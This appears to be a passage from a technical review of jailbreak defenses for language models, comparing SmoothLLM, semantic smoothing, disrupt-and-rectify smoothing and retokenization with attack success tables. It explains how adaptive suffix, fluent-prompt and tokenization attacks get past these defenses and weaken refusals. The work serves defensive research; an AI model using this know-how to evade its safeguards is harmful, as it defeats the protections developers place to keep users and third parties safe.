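SmoothLLM needs *N* responses for every prompt. Robey and colleagues consider this a small amount of computation because the defense uses at most about 20 queries, while the attack uses about 256,000 to produce one suffix. This comparison understates the defense's overhead, because an attacker can reuse a suffix many times, while the defender has to run the extra queries on every request, including harmless ones.

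The noise also makes harmless prompts harder to understand. Replacing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, and GPT-5.4 was less accurate when only a tenth of the words had typos.

The table shows Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, the test of practical common sense, with *q* = 5%. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Copies | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.7% | 76.7% |
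| 2 | 55.1% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 64.3% | 70.3% |

The best result, 70.3%, comes from patches, which damage one part of the prompt and leave the rest readable. But patches were also the weakest defense in the two-copy test. With swaps, which protected Vicuna much better, Llama 2 lost almost half of its margin over guessing even with 20 copies. With two copies, it scored only five points above guessing, and the two-copy attack test used twice as much noise as this accuracy test. The setting that made SmoothLLM seem to need few queries therefore greatly reduced accuracy.

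Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that uses the noisy copies only to decide whether to answer and, if so, answers the original prompt. With this variant, the model followed instructions as well as the undefended model at every noise level. Protection was similar to that of the standard version. On Vicuna, suffix attacks succeeded 0% of the time and fluent prompts 43% of the time.

However, the paper's wording of the rule doesn't fit these results. It says that the system answers the original prompt unless every copy is jailbroken. A suffix that failed on just one noisy copy would then get an answer to its intact prompt, so the attack could still succeed. The results make more sense if the system answers the original prompt only when none of the copies leads to a refusal. That rule would protect the quality of the answers, but a single mistaken refusal would block a harmless request.

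### An adaptive test with a stand-in

The suffixes in these experiments were made for undefended models. An adaptive attacker would look for a suffix that keeps working when some of its characters change. The usual search uses the model's gradient, but it can't be applied directly to SmoothLLM because the random edits and the vote have no gradient. Averaging the gradients over several noisy copies doesn't work either, because the number of tokens in the suffix depends on the typos, so the gradients have different dimensions and can't be added together.

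Robey and colleagues instead optimized suffixes against a stand-in for SmoothLLM. The stand-in randomly changes tokens rather than characters, which keeps the number of tokens fixed. When they tested these suffixes on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt, the suffixes were no more successful than ones optimized against an undefended model.

This is weak evidence that no better suffix exists. A suffix that works after random token changes may fail after random character changes, since one wrong letter can turn a token into several others. The test therefore shows that random token changes are a poor stand-in for an attacker to use. An attacker also doesn't need a gradient if they can send prompts to the defended system and learn from its replies.

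### Success that fades instead of stopping

The *k*-unstable assumption says that an attack stops working completely after *k* changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this in November 2025 by changing different numbers of characters in attacks on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success rates fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. For suffixes and swaps on Llama 2, the success rate after *i* changes was close to

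0.292 *e*<sup>−0.376*i*</sup> + 0.013

which gives about 15% after two changes, 4% after six and 2% after ten. On this curve, the success rate never falls below 1.3%, so no value of *k* makes the original assumption true.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker assumption. A suffix is (*k*, *ε*)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most *ε* once at least *k* of its characters have changed. The original assumption is similar to the special case *ε* = 0. If *P*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that at least *k* edits change the suffix, then

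*α* ≥ (1 − *ε*) *P*<sub>k</sub>

and the defender can put this lower bound into the same voting formula as before. The bound is cautious, because it treats every copy with fewer than *k* changes as jailbroken.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of suffix attacks on Llama 2 and chooses *ε* = 0.05. On the fitted curve, the attack success rate drops below 5% at six changes, so *k* = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and *q* = 10%, *P*<sub>k</sub> is about 97.8%, which makes *α* at least 92.9%. They suggest ten copies, but by their formula two would be enough, since the chance that both are jailbroken is at most 0.5%.

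The weak point is the defender's estimate of *ε*. In the voting formula, *ε* is the probability that one particular suffix survives the noise, but the curve shows an average over many suffixes. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is 5%, so the defender sets *ε* to 0.05 and calculates that ten copies will stop more than 99.9% of attacks. The defense actually stops 95% however many copies it uses, and an attacker who finds one of the durable suffixes succeeds every time.

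Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker doesn't adapt, and they warn that the fitted curve may not apply to other models and attacks. They also found that the success rate of fluent prompts fell more slowly and leveled off at a higher value. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defense meant to provide a guarantee by randomly removing parts of the user's text while keeping the system's instructions fixed.

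### Jailbreaks that rely on meaning

Many jailbreaks have no separate suffix that noise can break. They surround the request with a story, a role to play or a hypothetical situation, all in ordinary language. Changing a tenth of the characters leaves this framing recognizable. In the formula, *k* is larger than the number of characters the defense changes, so the vote should give roughly the same result as the undefended model.

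Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested this prediction in *Breaking the Assumptions* in August 2026. They tried 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with swaps at *q* = 10%. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 |
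| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 |

Overall, 91 of 600 attempts succeeded with SmoothLLM and 80 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the audit doesn't show that the defense does harm on average, but it gives no sign of protection either. The choice of model mattered far more than the defense, since four of the six models refused every prompt without SmoothLLM.

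Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% is the most worrying result. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise preserves the prompt's meaning but makes it look less like the harmful requests the model learned to refuse. The vote itself could also cause the rise. A prompt that succeeds 80% of the time on a single try wins a vote over ten copies 97% of the time, even if the noise has no effect. Running the vote on unaltered copies would separate the two explanations, but the audit didn't include that test.

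The rise may also be partly due to chance. On its own, it is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest rise in 30 comparisons of a model with and without a defense. The audit's other results suggest that the measurements are noisy. For example, the Erase-and-Check defense deletes stretches of text from the end of a prompt and uses a filter to check what is left. It only screens prompts, so it shouldn't be able to cause a jailbreak, yet jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 11% of the time with it and 0% without it.

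Erase-and-Check and the filter for improbable text also rely on properties that suffixes have and fluent prompts lack. The success rate was 13.16% whether Erase-and-Check deleted a tenth of the prompt or half of it, because the harmful meaning was spread throughout the text. The filter flagged nothing as improbable in 3,000 tests.

None of the attackers in the audit adapted to the defenses. That makes the lack of protection more serious, since anyone could copy these prompts from the internet. But the audit covers only 100 prompts and provides little evidence about larger commercial models with additional safeguards.

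### Rewriting the copies instead of misspelling them

If fluent jailbreaks depend on how a request is framed, a defense could try to change the framing. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept the vote but replaced the random characters with rewriting. The language model itself rewrites each copy in one of seven ways:

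- correcting the spelling and grammar
- putting the verbs in the past tense
- replacing words with synonyms
- translating the text
- summarizing it
- paraphrasing it
- reformatting it with headings and lists

Different rewrites suit different prompts. Spelling correction changes much of a nonsense suffix but little of a fluent jailbreak, which has few misspellings. A summary can drop the fictional story around a harmful request, but it can also drop details from a harmless one. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt, rewarding it when the language model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. The network learned to favor summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes for harmless prompts.

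The table compares the defenses on Vicuna, with all figures in percentages. The second column shows how often the model's responses met the requirements of harmless instructions, and the remaining columns show attack success rates. "Reused" attacks were made for the undefended model, while adaptive attacks ran directly against the defended system. Both kinds of adaptive attack use fluent prompts, and the second refines them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful prompts.

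| Defense | Harmless instructions followed | Reused suffixes | Reused fluent prompts | Adaptive rewriting | Adaptive genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 90 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 18.7 | 0 | 46 | 48 | 56 |
| SmoothLLM, patches | 29.2 | 8 | 54 | 52 | 74 |
| Semantic smoothing, random rewrites | 30.7 | 8 | 44 | 58 | 68 |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 44.2 | 2 | 20 | 34 | 42 |

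When a trained network chose the rewrites, Vicuna followed instructions almost as well as it did without a defense, and attacks succeeded less often than against SmoothLLM, except for attacks that reused suffixes. Choosing rewrites at random removed most of these advantages. Random choice did worse than SmoothLLM with swaps against both adaptive attacks, so the benefit comes largely from the network.

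The comparison somewhat favors that network because its training data included the same kinds of suffix and fluent attacks, as well as other prompts from the same benchmark of harmless instructions. The learned choice also reduced instruction following more for Llama 2 than for Vicuna, with Llama 2's rate falling from 44.7% without a defense to 31.1%.

Semantic smoothing was less effective against adaptive attacks. Fluent rewriting succeeded on 20% of requests when the attacker reused old prompts and on 34% when the attacker worked against the defended system. The test included only 50 harmful requests, so each one counts for two percentage points.

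Semantic smoothing also has trouble with prompts whose meaning is harmful, because a faithful rewrite preserves that meaning and a less faithful one would damage harmless requests. In the August 2026 audit, fluent jailbreaks succeeded an average of 16.00% of the time with semantic smoothing, compared with 13.33% without a defense. Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 32% and Granite's from 56% to 62.5%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a rewrite sometimes turns a request into a form the model hasn't learned to refuse.

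### Disrupting the prompt and then repairing it

In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined the two approaches. Their method has four steps:

1. **Disrupt.** Make several copies of the prompt and randomly alter some characters or words in each.
2. **Rectify.** Turn each damaged copy back into normal text with one of the seven rewrites from semantic smoothing.
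3. **Vote.** Run the model on each rewritten copy and count how many responses are refusals.
4. **Respond.** Answer the original question if more than half of the copies led to an answer. Otherwise, return one of the refusals.

The noise is meant to disrupt the attack, and the rewriting is meant to clean up the garbled text before the model processes it. The rewriting could undo the noise by restoring the original prompt exactly. Lin and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the noise changes the text in a few separate places, while the rewriting rephrases all of it. In their examples, the repaired prompts differed considerably from the originals.

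Answering the original question also keeps the drop in performance on harmless prompts small. The table shows the percentage of harmless instructions each model followed. Both semantic smoothing and the new method used a trained network to choose the rewrites.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 44.0 |
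| Semantic smoothing | 35.4 | 30.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Disrupt and rectify | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 |

Disrupting and rectifying prompts lowered scores by 1.4 to 3.6 points, while SmoothLLM roughly halved the scores of the three open models. Disrupting and rectifying also reduced the success rate of reused suffixes to 1% or less on those models.

For the adaptive test, Lin and colleagues ran the fluent rewriting attack directly against each defended system. These are the success rates in percent:

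| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 60 | 8 | 28 | 40 |
| Semantic smoothing | 28 | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Disrupt and rectify | 22 | 2 | 12 | 16 |

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing had the lowest attack success rate of the three on every model, though it was only slightly lower than semantic smoothing's. Erase-and-Check had even lower rates, between 2% and 12%, but it reduced performance on harmless instructions about as much as SmoothLLM did.

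The adaptive test was fairly mild. Lin and colleagues used an existing attack that learned from the defended system's replies, and they did not redesign it to exploit the noise or the rewriting. Against the new method, it succeeded at most four percentage points more often than reused prompts did. They also tested a stronger fluent attack, which combines several jailbreak strategies. With reused prompts, it succeeded 38% of the time against the new defense on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5. They did not run this attack adaptively, although it had worked on GPT-3.5 and so doesn't need access to a model's weights.

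The "guarantee" in the paper's title concerns the vote, not the attack. It states that the defense stops an attack with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

*α* ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/*δ*) / (2*N*) )

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires *α* to be at least 0.887. The exact voting formula reaches 95% at an *α* of only about 0.70, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. With fewer than six copies, the bound requires an *α* above 1, which is impossible, so it gives no information about the two-copy setting they recommend when speed matters.

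More importantly, the bound doesn't show that *α* is high for any real attack. Lin and colleagues assume that *α* grows by at least a fixed amount with each increase in noise. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum. A fluent jailbreak that still works after both the noise and the rewriting would violate the assumption, and voting would then help the attacker.

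The method is also slow. With ten copies, a response took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single query. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and still stopped at least 99% of suffix attacks in the paper's test, but that test didn't include fluent prompts.

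## Splitting prompts into different tokens to disrupt jailbreaks

SmoothLLM disrupts optimized suffixes by misspelling the prompt, which also makes harmless requests harder to understand. Retokenization leaves every letter in place and changes only how the tokenizer divides the text. It also needs only one response per prompt, while SmoothLLM takes a vote over many. On models from 2023, retokenization stopped some suffix attacks but made the models refuse plain harmful requests less reliably.

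### Building tokens by merging

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large sample of text into single characters or bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. It records the merges in order. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly applies the earliest merge on the list that fits.

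Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, use the word "unrelated" as an example. Suppose BPE's merge list contains only these eight merges, in this order: r+e, a+t, e+d, u+n, at+ed, re+l, rel+ated, un+related. Standard BPE applies all eight and produces a single token.

BPE-dropout randomizes this procedure. At each step, it skips each available merge with probability *p* and applies the earliest one left. A skipped merge becomes available again at the next step, but the process stops if it skips every available merge in the same step. The table compares the usual procedure with one possible run of BPE-dropout.

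| Step | Usual tokens (*p* = 0) | One random draw | Merge skipped in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | u n r e l a t e d | u n r e l a t e d | |
| 1 | u n re l a t e d | u n re l a t e d | none |
| 2 | u n re l at e d | u n re l a t ed | a+t |
| 3 | u n re l at ed | u n re l at ed | none |
| 4 | un re l at ed | un re l at ed | none |
| 5 | un re l ated | un rel at ed | at+ed |
| 6 | un rel ated | un rel at ed (stops) | at+ed |
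| 7 | un related | | |
| 8 | unrelated | | |

The model receives four tokens instead of one, but the text is still "unrelated". Another random draw might give "un" and "related". With *p* = 0.4, the whole word becomes one token at most 36% of the time, because each of the last two merges is the only one available at its step and has a 60% chance of happening. With *p* = 1, the word is always split into single characters.

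The same value of *p* can have very different effects with different tokenizers. Provilkov and colleagues found that *p* = 0.1 made French text about 1.25 times as long in tokens. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) applied BPE-dropout to a 15-word sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer. It added an average of less than one split at *p* = 0.1 and 22 at *p* = 0.5, where individual draws ranged from 6 to 44.

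### A training method turned into a defense

Provilkov and colleagues created BPE-dropout to train translation models. A model that always sees a word split in the same way learns little about the word's parts, so they split the training text at random, usually with *p* = 0.1, and returned to the usual tokens after training. This raised translation scores by up to 2.3 BLEU and also helped with misspelled input.

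In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and split the prompts at random. They reasoned that an optimized suffix probably depends on a particular combination of tokens, since a program chose them for their joint effect on the model. If each of a suffix's 20 tokens has a 90% chance of staying whole, the original sequence reaches the model only about 12% of the time.

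Splitting should disrupt ordinary text less than jailbreaks, because the meaning of ordinary text doesn't depend on one exact sequence of tokens. Training data also contains many broken words because of misspellings and odd spacing. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 could usually rebuild a split word from its pieces.

### Results from 2023

Jain and colleagues optimized suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on those models and a third, Falcon, which has a different vocabulary. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four runs. A plain request has no suffix.

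| Model | Suffix, usual tokens | Suffix, *p* = 0.4 | Plain request, usual tokens | Plain request, *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

Of the rates tested, 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half of the suffix attacks still succeeded. Few suffixes are likely to have kept all their tokens at that rate, so many of the successful ones must work without their exact token sequence. More splitting also makes prompts harder for the model to understand. In one example, Vicuna complied when the prompt was tokenized as usual, refused at *p* = 0.4, and at *p* = 0.8 replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

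The paper describes Falcon's result as unchanged, although its table shows a rise from 70% to 78%. Falcon already complied with 78% of plain requests, so the suffixes hadn't helped the attacker and the defense had nothing to disrupt.

The splitting also worsened answers to ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, Vicuna's score fell from 54.41% to 47.64% and Guanaco's from 53.23% to 48.94%.

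For an adaptive test, Jain and colleagues used suffixes of single characters separated by spaces, which leave the tokenizer almost nothing to split. On Vicuna, these suffixes succeeded 7% of the time without the defense, about as often as plain requests, so they are a weak test of it there. On Guanaco, BPE-dropout lowered their success rate from 77% to 50%, perhaps because it also split the request in front of the suffix. On Falcon, the rate fell from 87% to 81%.

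The main weakness of this test is that Jain and colleagues optimized the suffixes with BPE-dropout switched off. Their attack accounted for the idea behind the defense, but they didn't use the defended model's responses to optimize the suffixes. The results therefore can't rule out a suffix that works across many random splits.

### Why models refuse split requests less often

On Vicuna, splitting plain harmful requests raised compliance from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to refuse requests made of the usual tokens. Pre-training exposes a model to huge amounts of messy text, including broken words, but safety training uses far fewer examples, normally in their usual tokens. A model may therefore understand a split request without connecting it to the requests it learned to refuse. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) confirmed on newer models that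 unusual tokenization can weaken refusals.

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) saw a larger effect on Vicuna with only *p* = 0.2. The success rate of plain requests rose from 8% to 30%. But they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was confused or off-topic. When GPT-4 rated the harm in each reply from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), the average rose only from 1.34 to 1.58. On another set of plain requests, Llama 2's success rate rose from 2% to 15%, but its harm score rose only from 1.01 to 1.04. Most of the lost refusals therefore probably became harmless replies rather than useful instructions.

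### Comparison with other defenses

The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for Vicuna. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, followed by the average harm score. The last column covers the fluent rewriting attack described earlier.

| Defense | Plain requests | Optimized suffixes | Fluent rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (1.34) | 100 (4.70) | 88 (4.66) |
| Retokenization | 30 (1.58) | 42 (1.58) | 76 (3.76) |
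| Paraphrasing the prompt | 14 (1.58) | 20 (1.80) | 26 (2.02) |
| Rejecting improbable text | 8 (1.34) | 0 (1.02) | 88 (4.66) |
| Reminder to answer responsibly | 0 (1.06) | 42 (2.76) | 48 (2.72) |
| Model checks its own reply | 0 (1.14) | 12 (1.40) | 12 (1.60) |
| SafeDecoding | 0 (1.00) | 4 (1.12) | 4 (1.22) |

Retokenization did better against suffixes by harm score than its 42% success rate suggests. Replies to prompts with a suffix were no more harmful than replies to plain requests, so the suffix no longer added harm. Retokenization did little against fluent rewriting, and Pratap and colleagues found the same for other defenses that assume the attack uses a fragile suffix.

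SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues' own method, acts on the reply instead of the prompt. It compares the model with a copy trained further to refuse, and uses the difference to make a refusal more likely in the first two tokens of the reply. It had the lowest attack success rates in the table, apart from the filter's result on suffixes.

Retokenization's main advantage is speed. It increased the time per token by 3% to 4%, while paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 took about twice as long as using no defense. But two other quick defenses in the table, the filter for improbable text and the reminder, did not make Vicuna more likely to answer plain harmful requests.

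Jain and colleagues also found retokenization weaker than the alternatives. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate of suffixes on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, but reduced performance on ordinary instructions by about 10%. A filter for improbable text caught nearly every suffix, but flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts.

Paraphrasing still works well on a newer model, but it makes the model refuse many harmless questions. In *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak defenses, paraphrasing held the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67%. In a test of excessive caution, the model refused 33.2% of harmless questions with paraphrasing, compared with 10% under SmoothLLM.

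### How well newer models understand split text

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on benchmark prompts that were randomly split into tokens, using 20 benchmarks. The models had no special training for this. The table shows what percentage of their normal performance they kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
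| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models that did better on the usual tokens also lost less accuracy from splitting. On grade-school mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 81.2% and OLMo 2's from 73.9% to 50.8%. Different tokens can even improve accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama 3.1's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

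This tolerance appears when developers train a model to follow instructions. Before that stage, a model mostly continues text in the same style. When given split text, it produced misspelled continuations such as "I aam glade tio hear", as if the prompt had been full of typos. After instruction training, models answered the same kind of prompt in normal English.

Splitting prompts into different tokens reduces performance more in other languages than results for English suggest. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested random splits in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Llama's loss is about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured, although the tasks also differ. Splitting reduced performance more in languages whose words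 already take more tokens.

In some languages, retokenization would change a prompt's tokens very little. Ghosh and Jyothi left Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages out of their main comparison because Qwen's usual tokens for them are already close to single characters.

### Training on random splits

Jain and colleagues suggested addressing the lost refusals by using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that the model also learns to refuse split versions of harmful requests, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Steger and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions under random splits.

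A Llama model with about one billion parameters answered 94% of multiple-choice spelling questions correctly after fine-tuning on the usual tokens. One such question asked which of four words ends in "o". Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on random splits, and to 6.1% when an attacker chose the splits to cause errors. Fine-tuning on random splits raised accuracy against the attacker to 69.6%, with no meaningful loss on the usual tokens and no extra computation when answering.

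BPE-dropout improved robustness too, but it produces some splits far more often than others. Methods that gave every split of a given length the same chance did as well or better, probably because they left fewer unfamiliar splits for an attacker to find.

Random splits had a worse trade-off in pre-training. A 50-million-parameter model that Steger and colleagues pre-trained on them predicted normally tokenized text less well than one pre-trained on the usual tokens. Some of the benefit required no training. Putting five solved examples with random splits in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its accuracy against the attacker from 18.8% to about 50%.

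These results make the remedy plausible, but refusing is a different task from answering questions about letters. Splitting a word can make such questions easier by exposing its letters, and some models trained on random splits scored higher on split questions than on normal ones. In Ghosh and Jyothi's broader multilingual tests, fine-tuning on several tokenizations also helped, and training on English alone improved robustness in other languages, but neither study measured refusals.

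Refusal training can also fail for reasons unrelated to tokens. Jain and colleagues trained the Alpaca model further on data in which 20% of the examples paired harmful prompts with refusals. Its compliance with plain harmful requests fell only from 95% to 89%, and with an adversarial suffix it stayed at about 95%. Adding random splits to such weak training would probably not help much. Developers would also need to split harmless requests and pair them with normal answers, because a model that saw unusual tokens only in harmful examples could learn to refuse any text that contains them.
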